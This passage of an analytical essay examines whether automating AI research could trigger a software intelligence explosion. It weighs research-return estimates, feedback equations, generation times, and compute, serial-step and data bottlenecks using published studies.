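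### Software progress with a fixed stock of chips

A software-driven intelligence explosion would have to happen without many more chips, but the historical rates of software progress come from a period when the computation in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. If some algorithms help only at greater scale, part of the measured software progress would stop when computing power stopped growing.

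Gundlach's figures give a rough idea of how large that part is. For training runs fixed at 10^18 operations, he estimates a 155-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or a factor of 1.6 a year, compared with 2.1 a year when training runs grow along the trend for notable models. Without growing computing power, progress might have been even slower than 1.6 a year, because researchers might never have recognised the best designs if they could only test them on small models.

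Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how progress could stall. In the usual model, capabilities equal algorithmic efficiency A times training computation T. In the extreme case, capabilities equal T times the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes capabilities ten times greater in both models. Raising A further, to 100,000, makes them another thousand times greater in the usual model but doesn't change them in the extreme case. Large numbers of AI researchers could then invent much better algorithms that no existing computer is big enough to exploit.

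They also give a reason the real limit may be less strict. Researchers looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If the number of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. The historical record can't show how much they would find, because no leading developer has had to try.

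Ho thinks such discoveries are probably hard, or someone would have made them already, but he gives about a 15 percent chance that automated AI research would produce a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. The size of that speedup depends on how fast efficiency grows now, which is disputed. If it grows tenfold a year, the gain equals five ordinary years of progress, a speedup of 5, while threefold annual growth would make the speedup about 10. Estimates of r calculated from these series are uncertain for the same reason.

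### The falling price of using a model

Prices for using AI models have fallen even faster than training requirements. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Cottier and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the level.

But these prices, like those of chips, include the seller's profit, so they can drop when a competitor arrives even if no company has improved its software. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study by Gundlach and colleagues, reduces both effects by looking only at models that anyone may download and run, and by dividing out the decline in hardware prices. The remaining gain is around 3× per year, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

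That remainder matters for automated research because the same chips can run more AI researchers when inference takes less compute. Part of the remainder comes from small models that developers trained for longer or distilled from larger ones, which shifts some of the compute from running the model to making it.

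## Whether AI that improves AI would keep speeding up

Under full automation, progress in AI software would keep accelerating if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1. Most estimates put r somewhat above 1, with wide margins of error. Even if they are right, reaching a thousandfold speed also depends on how much improvement is left to make and how quickly each AI system can produce its successor.

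Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an example of AI researchers that write papers. The example starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, progress slows down, because two researchers need three months to write six papers and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18.

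Now suppose the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. They then last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. If each doubling kept taking three-quarters as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both examples, but progress slows only in the first, because there each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last while the workforce only doubles.

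### The feedback equation

Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced for technology in general. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour, meaning the number of researchers weighted by how productive they are. Then:

rate of improvement in A = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ, familiar from chip research, is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

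growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, the growth rate halves each time the software becomes twice as good.

While people do the research, software's growth rate stays steady only if the workforce grows fast enough for E^λ to rise as fast as A^β. Software then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour, so r = λ/β.

Under full automation, the researchers are themselves AI software, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with A and absorbing the constants into a new one, k, gives:

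growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Each improvement in software therefore raises the growth rate only if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above 1. If λ equals β, software improves at a constant exponential rate. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but his threshold is in the same place.)

Chan and colleagues give two justifications for making labour proportional to software quality, A. If A measures how efficiently a finished model runs, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, doubling A gives them a more capable system, and one has to assume the extra capability is worth as much as doubling the workforce. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable".

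Research may require a level of intelligence that adding more researchers cannot make up for. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. For this reason, Ord says the equation models a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He sees it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that helped more than making them cheaper.

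### Estimates of r for AI software

Forethought bases its value of r mainly on an Epoch AI estimate for computer vision, which measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. The estimate has a median of 1.4 and a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that systems need when learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

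Forethought then adjusts for what these figures leave out. Better methods for refining a model after its initial training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by another factor of two, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. A fixed stock of chips would make good algorithms harder to find, so Forethought lowers its guess for a software-driven intelligence explosion to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are judgement calls, and they are as large as the statistical uncertainty in the original estimate.

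Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort and earlier estimates of algorithmic efficiency to measure progress. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

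Ho and Whitfill also measured effort using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing power rose about 3.7-fold a year, and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Effort then grew at a logarithmic rate of 1.15 a year and efficiency at 1.1. Dividing the efficiency rate by the effort rate gives an r of about 0.96.

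This estimate of r is close enough to 1 that the dispute over the rate of software progress determines whether r is above or below 1. Using the same data on effort, r is 0.6 if efficiency doubles each year and 2.0 if it rises tenfold each year, which is Anson Ho's best guess when he includes the later stages of training.

### Why the estimates could be wrong

Computing power grew quickly throughout the period these estimates cover. Since some improvements, like the Transformer, help mainly at large scale, part of the apparent return on research may have come from larger training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that this biases estimates of r upward and that r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

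The measures of effort are also crude. Counts of papers, or of the people who write them, give a minor conference paper as much weight as the invention of the Transformer, and they leave out contributions from neighbouring fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and came to language models from computer vision. Leaving out a neighbouring field doesn't bias the estimate of r if its effort grew at the same rate. But academic research probably grew more slowly than the AI companies did, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

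Existing estimates also use training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends most directly on how efficiently a finished model runs. Nobody knows whether research pays off equally well for both. Most estimates omit refinements made after the initial training and the software tools that let a model act on its own. Chan and colleagues think these omissions could make estimates of r too low. So could assuming that greater capability is worth no more than extra researchers, since a huge group of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

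Ho and Whitfill's numbers are also hard to apply to AI labour alone, because they use the number of papers to represent everything that goes into research. That includes the computing power for experiments, which would hardly grow in a software-driven intelligence explosion. Using a common economic formula, they calculate that the appropriate r is only a third as large, which puts all their estimates below 1. The formula may exaggerate how much experiments depend on chips, but their central values of 1.2 to 1.9 don't account for this bottleneck at all.

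Finally, the equation comes from economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The evidence makes it plausible that r is above 1, and perhaps more likely than not if computing power is no obstacle, but is far from establishing this.

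### From ten times faster to a thousand times faster

To estimate how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates from the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, which is one estimate of the current pace of software progress.

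If each doubling of software quality comes 1.31 times faster than the last, progress is ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues rounded this up to nine and added up their durations (4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on), which total about 17 months. By then, software would be several hundred times better than at the start.

They stop there, but if the same equation is carried further, progress would be a hundred times faster than today after 18.8 months and a thousand times faster after 19.0 months, less than two months after it reached ten times. Software quality would then double every three and a half hours, and the equation would reach infinity within another day.

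The equation reaches the thousandfold speed so soon only because it has software improving enormously in those last two months. Getting there takes about 26 doublings of software quality, a roughly 50-million-fold gain. By one of the higher estimates, language-model efficiency doubled about 14 times between 2012 and 2023, even with computing power growing rapidly. If improvements ran out after a 1,000-fold gain, progress would be at most about 15 times faster than today.

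The required gain is also extremely sensitive to λ and β. The table shows the gain for other values of each, with the first doubling still taking 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Months until 10 times faster | Software gain by then | Software gain needed for 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.01 | 1.9 | 9 | 13-fold | 2,000-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 | 370-fold | 50-million-fold |
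| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 | 3,900-fold | 60-billion-fold |
| 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 31 | 100,000-fold | 10^15-fold |

The highest and lowest values of r in the table are both central estimates from Ho and Whitfill's data, for different fields. At the highest r, reaching a thousandfold speed requires less improvement than AI software has already had, while at the lowest it requires a million-billion-fold improvement.

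The table includes a row with a λ of 1 because the published example uses 1.40, which is oddly high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which implies that each researcher gets more done as the field becomes more crowded. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Reducing it to 1 without changing r raises the gain needed for a thousandfold speed by a factor of about 1,200, so r alone does not determine how quickly progress would accelerate.

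Nobody knows how much room for improvement AI software has. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical and computational limits. Forethought sees no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above the level of human researchers. One of its arguments is that developers will probably train the first fully automated researchers with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, so much more efficient learning should be possible. This comparison makes a gain of several orders of magnitude plausible, but whether the factor is a thousand or a hundred million is a guess, and the top speed of progress would be very different in the two cases.

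### Compared with what?

These speeds are all relative to today's pace. The progress multiplier, which compares progress with AI to progress without it at the same stage, rises much sooner than the pace does. When software in Chan and colleagues' example has improved about 140-fold, the AI workforce is also 140 times larger than at the start. With a λ of 1.40, this larger workforce makes progress 1,000 times faster than the original workforce could at that stage. But improvements have become much harder to find, so the pace is only about seven times today's.

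For any λ, the pace relative to today is the progress multiplier raised to the power 1 − 1/r. If r is 1, progress stays at today's pace even if the multiplier reaches a thousand or a million. If r is 1.39, a thousand times today's pace requires a multiplier of about 60 billion.

### A large speedup without runaway growth

The example starts at today's pace, but full automation could itself cause a sudden jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of words, per day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues consider 2 million to 200 million a reasonable range.

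This assumes that expert-level AI systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems, which may be far too optimistic at first. Forethought points out that if an AI system initially has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, 10 million systems would do only as much work as a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would later bring the cost down.

Forethought roughly guesses that full automation would shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. Progress would then be three to six times faster, far less than the equation would give for a workforce thousands of times larger. If the first doubling takes one month and Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β hold, progress reaches a thousand times today's pace in a little over four months. Reaching that pace takes a roughly million-fold gain in software efficiency,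 instead of a 50-million-fold one, because the initial speedup from automation provides part of the increase.

A jump of this kind doesn't require r to be above 1. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in slightly less than a year. At the usual six months per doubling, the same improvement would take two and a half years.

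The speedup fades slowly, and after about 14 months a doubling again takes around six months. Progress is fast in the first year because the research workforce is suddenly much larger. An r below 1 means only that this workforce cannot enlarge itself quickly enough to sustain that pace.

Part of the speedup can last if the stock of chips keeps growing. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had pointed out that automation would speed up progress even without a software-driven intelligence explosion, and Forethought made its *Speed-up calculator* in response. The calculator assumes that computing power keeps growing at a constant exponential rate, so the AI workforce grows both because there are more chips and because each chip can run more AI researchers.

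The feedback equation gives a rough estimate of how large a lasting speedup could be. Suppose the stock of chips grows as fast as the human research workforce did before automation. Better software then enlarges the automated workforce, which improves the software further. When r is below the threshold of 1, each round adds less than the last, and together the rounds multiply the steady growth rate by 1/(1 − r). Software progress is then twice as fast as before if r is 0.5, 3.3 times as fast if r is 0.7, and ten times as fast if r is 0.9, all without runaway growth. A lasting thousandfold speedup below the threshold would require an r of 0.999, which would be a very unlikely coincidence.

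In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be*, Forethought simulated the first year after full automation under many combinations of assumptions, with computing power held constant. It concludes that AI progress that year could easily average more than 3 times the recent pace from software and hardware combined, and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works. Reaching 30 times would take about 60 years of software progress in one year. If efficiency normally triples annually, that is a gain of more than 10^28, more than the total number of operations in a large training run today. The limit applies to the year's average, so if progress were briefly a thousand times faster, it would have to be far slower for most of the year.

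### The time it takes to go around the loop

The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made the AI researchers better. But developers have to build a discovery into a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. He shows that it determines whether growth could become infinite in a finite time, as the equation predicts for any r above 1.

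Ord starts by letting the speed of improvement be any function f(A) of the current level of ability, A, not only a power of A. The time to get from the starting level to infinity is then the integral of 1/f(A), which adds up the time each small step takes. This total is finite if the speed is proportional to A^1.1, but infinite if it is proportional to A × log(A), even though growth in that case eventually outpaces every exponential. Growth of this second kind could occur if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers.

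Such functions are a narrow exception between ordinary exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in the continuous version, but they are the normal case when improvement comes in separate steps. Suppose each new system adds the square of the current ability. Starting from 10, ability rises to 110, 12,210, and then about 149 million. The continuous equation would reach infinity at a definite date, but ability here is finite after every step. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many steps fit before any given date, so ability can't become infinite by then, however much each step adds.

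By Ord's theorem, infinite growth in a finite time requires generation times that add up to a finite total and gains that add up to infinity. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year. The sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit, although very slowly, so with those times ability (A) stays finite even if each step multiplies it by 2^A. If the times shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, infinite growth is possible even with gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

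Ord does not expect ability to become literally infinite, and as far as he knows, neither does anyone else in the field. The theorem is useful because it shows that the most extreme acceleration could continue only if each step kept getting shorter, however large the gains per step. A falling doubling time is not enough evidence that steps are getting shorter, because it can also fall when each new system improves more on the last.

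Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving a model's initial training takes months. Developers can improve the software around a finished model in seconds, but if the model itself doesn't change, those gains probably run out quickly.

Forethought is more optimistic about shortening the loop. If training efficiency rises 30-fold, developers could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. They could repeat this to keep reducing training time. Forethought therefore expects that training is more likely to delay a software-driven intelligence explosion than to prevent it. This argument depends on large efficiency gains continuing. Shorter training runs also wouldn't remove other delays, such as testing a new system before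 trusting it with the next round of research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different threshold, based on the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. Burtsev's version is the boost that better AI gives to research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives the development process and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. More research effort speeds up this amplification, but only until the length of the development cycle limits it. Progress can also be fast when the number is below 1, for instance because a company spends heavily on research.

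Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. Growth is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, each cycle of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth may settle into a much steeper exponential, and it finally levels off as the room for improvement runs out. Nobody could tell from measurements taken during the second phase when it will end. If ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the pattern continues, it stays finite at every date, though it may look as if it is approaching infinity.

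A minimum time between generations is a much bigger obstacle to a thousandfold speedup than to a tenfold one. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months today, ten times that pace is a doubling every two weeks. With a new generation each month, each system would have to be between four and five times better than the last, which is a large gain but not an absurd one. At a thousand times today's pace, the monthly gain would be a factor of about 10^67, which is impossible. Even with a new generation every day, each would have to be about 160 times better than the last, and software that could improve 50-million-fold in total would reach that limit in three and a half days.

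Ord thinks progress could be dangerously fast even if the speedup from AI stayed constant. If AI made research go ten times as fast as it would have with human researchers alone, each year would bring a decade of progress.

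## What could hold the speedup down

The feedback equation assumes that AI takes over all of research and that adding researchers always speeds it up. But people may keep doing some of the work for years, and even a million AI researchers need chips to run an experiment and time for it to finish. Limits like these matter a great deal for a thousandfold speedup, though little for a speedup of two or three times.

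### The part that stays slow

The standard rule about partial speedups is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of a job goes S times faster and the rest goes at the old speed, then:

speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1/((1 − f) + f/S), where the denominator is the new duration as a share of the old one. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the law to science. In its example, 40 percent of the work goes 90 times faster, but the whole job goes only about 65 percent faster. Even if that 40 percent took no time at all, the whole job would go only about 67 percent faster, because the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

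If 95 percent of the work on a project becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes 20 times faster. A thousandfold speedup requires 99.9 percent of the work to become instant, which leaves one day of work at the old speed in a project that used to take 1,000 days. If AI does that 99.9 percent a thousand times faster instead of instantly, the project takes about two days, so it goes only about 500 times faster.

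Economists make a similar argument about tasks. Research needs ideas, code, experiments and judgement about which results to believe, and a shortage of one, which they call a weak link, can limit the benefit of having plenty of the others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models the gain from AI as depending on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from his work that computing power for running AI researchers becomes less valuable if it grows much faster than the human workforce. They give "lack of taste" as an example of why people might still be needed, meaning that AI systems may be poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

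How strict the limit is depends on whether plenty of one task can make up for too little of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the ceiling for a case in which AI does a share α of the tasks in unlimited amounts and a fixed human workforce does the rest. Compared with research by people alone, the most it can achieve is:

ceiling = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

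Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one can replace another. If σ is 0, they cannot replace one another at all, and the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the limit is squared:

| Share of tasks AI does | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |
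| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

With some substitution between tasks, a thousandfold speedup could be possible even if AI did only about 97 percent of them. Such substitution is plausible, since unlimited analysis might get more out of each experiment and leave fewer experiments for people to supervise. But nobody has measured σ, the elasticity of substitution, for the tasks that make up AI research.

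The usual reply to the weak-links argument is that the human share can shrink. Each time it halves, the Amdahl limit doubles, and going from 95 to 99.9 percent automation takes five to six halvings. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Tom Davidson and co-authors in which sufficiently fast automation of both hardware and software research could cause an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much these would slow the rest. Later halvings may also take longer, because the last tasks left to people are likely to be the hardest for AI.

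### Experiments and the chips they need

Even if research were fully automated, AI labour might be unable to replace the computing power needed for experiments. Researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of its products. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of those researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

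Economists describe such situations with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let L be research labour and K experiment compute, both equal to 1 today. With equal weights, the speed of progress is:

speed = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is 0.67, ρ is −0.5, so L^ρ is one divided by the square root of L, which approaches zero as labour grows without limit. With compute (K) still at 1, the rate of progress approaches ½ raised to the power −2, which is 4, so infinitely many AI researchers would make progress four times faster.

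Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives these ceilings for several values. The two middle columns below follow from the same formula.

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 3.8 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 109 times | 1,024 times |
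| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times | none |

Economists usually can't measure elasticity precisely enough to distinguish 0.83 from 0.91, yet that difference raises the ceiling on the speedup from 32 times to about 1,000 times. At an elasticity of 0.91, reaching even half the ceiling would take almost 300 billion times today's labour, so a thousandfold speedup with fixed compute more or less requires an elasticity of 1 or higher.

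The assumption of equal weights matters just as much. At the starting point, each input's weight should match its share of research spending. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, which lowers the ceiling at 0.91 from 1,024 to about 58. If compute were only a third of spending, the ceiling would rise to about 59,000.

According to Forethought, economists' estimates of this elasticity for labour and machines in other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which corresponds to ceilings between 2 and 100. Epoch AI has argued that an intelligence explosion would fizzle, using a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 6.

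Forethought doubts that these numbers apply to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to machines varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of extra workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around whatever they have plenty of, which AI researchers might do in days.

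These are good reasons to distrust the low estimates, but they don't supply a better one. Forethought settles on an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, largely because it finds a maximum speedup below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. It therefore bases the elasticity largely on a judgement about the maximum speedup, which the formula was supposed to calculate. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite the bottleneck.

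Another reason to doubt a low elasticity is that progress has not obviously run into a shortage of people, even though computing power at the leading companies has grown much faster than their staff for a decade. The formula treats both inputs alike, so at an elasticity of 0.67, unlimited chips would also make today's researchers at most four times faster. This argument is weaker if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because much of the extra computing power then goes into making each experiment bigger.

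### What four companies' spending can reveal

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each for one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. If salaries rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computation and companies use 2 percent more compute per employee in response, the elasticity is 2. If companies barely change the mix, it is close to 0. The researchers regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of the relative price, allowing for permanent differences between companies, and took the slope as the elasticity.

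The main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58. Compute became far cheaper relative to salaries, and AI companies bought so much more of it that salaries fell as a share of their spending. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

The other version assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest current models. Such experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than computation got cheaper. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu added the amount of computation in each company's training runs to the regression, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve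 nothing without extra experiments.

They show that, for any elasticity below 1, software progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips only if discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that even a human research team of constant size would cause an explosion. They find this condition fairly implausible, so this result nearly rules out an explosion, although their other result leaves one possible.

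The data are too weak to decide between them. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate for OpenAI in the same year puts the compute used for experiments at nine times that used for final training, a ratio 27 times higher. The error would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

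The assumption especially weakens the version with large experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation. Once the regression holds training compute fixed, only the number of employees is left to explain. The −0.10 then mostly reflects that staff numbers hardly moved with relative prices, which is weak evidence about experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out a problem with the main version too. If it were correct, adding training compute should have left the estimate of 2.58 roughly unchanged.

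A trial could provide much better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labour as well, possibly with AI systems in place of people. Their cheapest idea is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

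People who expect compute to be a weak constraint mostly argue that researchers could learn more from the chips they have. A researcher with unlimited help could design each experiment more carefully, stop unpromising runs early and check every piece of code for waste. Forethought also points out that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability.

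A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are useful. Better algorithms do not increase the number of these experiments a company can run, because it will use the same algorithms to make its largest model more capable. Whitfill and Wu express this number as the ratio of research compute to training compute, multiplied by a factor x for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative as one at full size, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed x gives only a one-time increase. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments.

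Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough computing power to run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and it apparently did not. This is a fair point against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, but it is less convincing as a forecast because companies' compute for smaller tests also grew rapidly over the same period.

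Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they think more research could improve the methods. But Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic advances that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This fits evidence that the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with model size.

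Some ways to improve AI, such as building better tools around a finished model, may need few large experiments. Forethought argues that developers need only one such route to work, so a bottleneck on experiments would have to block all of them to hold progress back. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so if a company's stock is fixed, assigning more chips to them leaves fewer for experiments.

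### Steps that have to follow one another

Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when a huge, state-funded sprint could produce human-level AI, observes that money speeds up research most easily when many teams can work on different approaches at once and get results quickly. Money helps much less if one problem has to be solved before the next can start, or if each test takes a long time.

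Suppose a research programme consists of 1,000 one-day experiments. A single team with one machine needs 1,000 days. If the experiments are independent, 1,000 machines can finish them in a day. But if 50 of them must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before, the programme takes at least 50 days, so the speedup is at most 20-fold.

The longest step in AI development is usually the training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If a company needs a year to produce a new model and three months of that is training, making everything else instant would give it four models a year instead of one. Developers could reduce the wait by shortening the run or by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either could go. These delays set a minimum for what Ord calls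 the generation time.

The feedback equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, explains why there must be a limit at any given moment. His paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* builds this limit into growth theory.

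In Trammell's example, engineers are trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and he assumes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort or the technology for using it all at the same time.

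He sees two separate obstacles in AI research. Within each experiment, some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run in parallel, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each experiment. A company also couldn't skip the waiting by trying everything at once, because even with a single bit per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings.

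The other obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers would have to choose different projects, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Copies of an AI system have an advantage because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But for now, copies of a model also share its blind spots. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr, though he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

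The long-run outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with research effort, the result of the feedback equation still holds and an explosion is possible. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology under study, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise forever. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs.

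Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he doesn't estimate which case applies. To find out, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small copy of GPT-2 faster, for a fixed period and measuring when extra agents stop helping. His paper also proposes studying past improvements to such a training program. If they work independently, people could have found them all at once, whereas improvements that help only in combination probably had to come in sequence.

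### Data and feedback from the outside world

AI systems learn from data, and faster thinking does not automatically produce more of it. Chan and colleagues write that, on current trends, new internet data will arrive too slowly after 2028 for AI to keep improving even at today's pace. Human experts can write demonstrations for a model to imitate, but they may struggle when the model is already better than they are at the task.

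Developers have partly avoided this limit in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model learns from its successes and failures. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change training code and measure whether the result improves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish data for initial training, where better filtering may give only a one-time boost, from data for later training, which AI systems could help produce in growing amounts.

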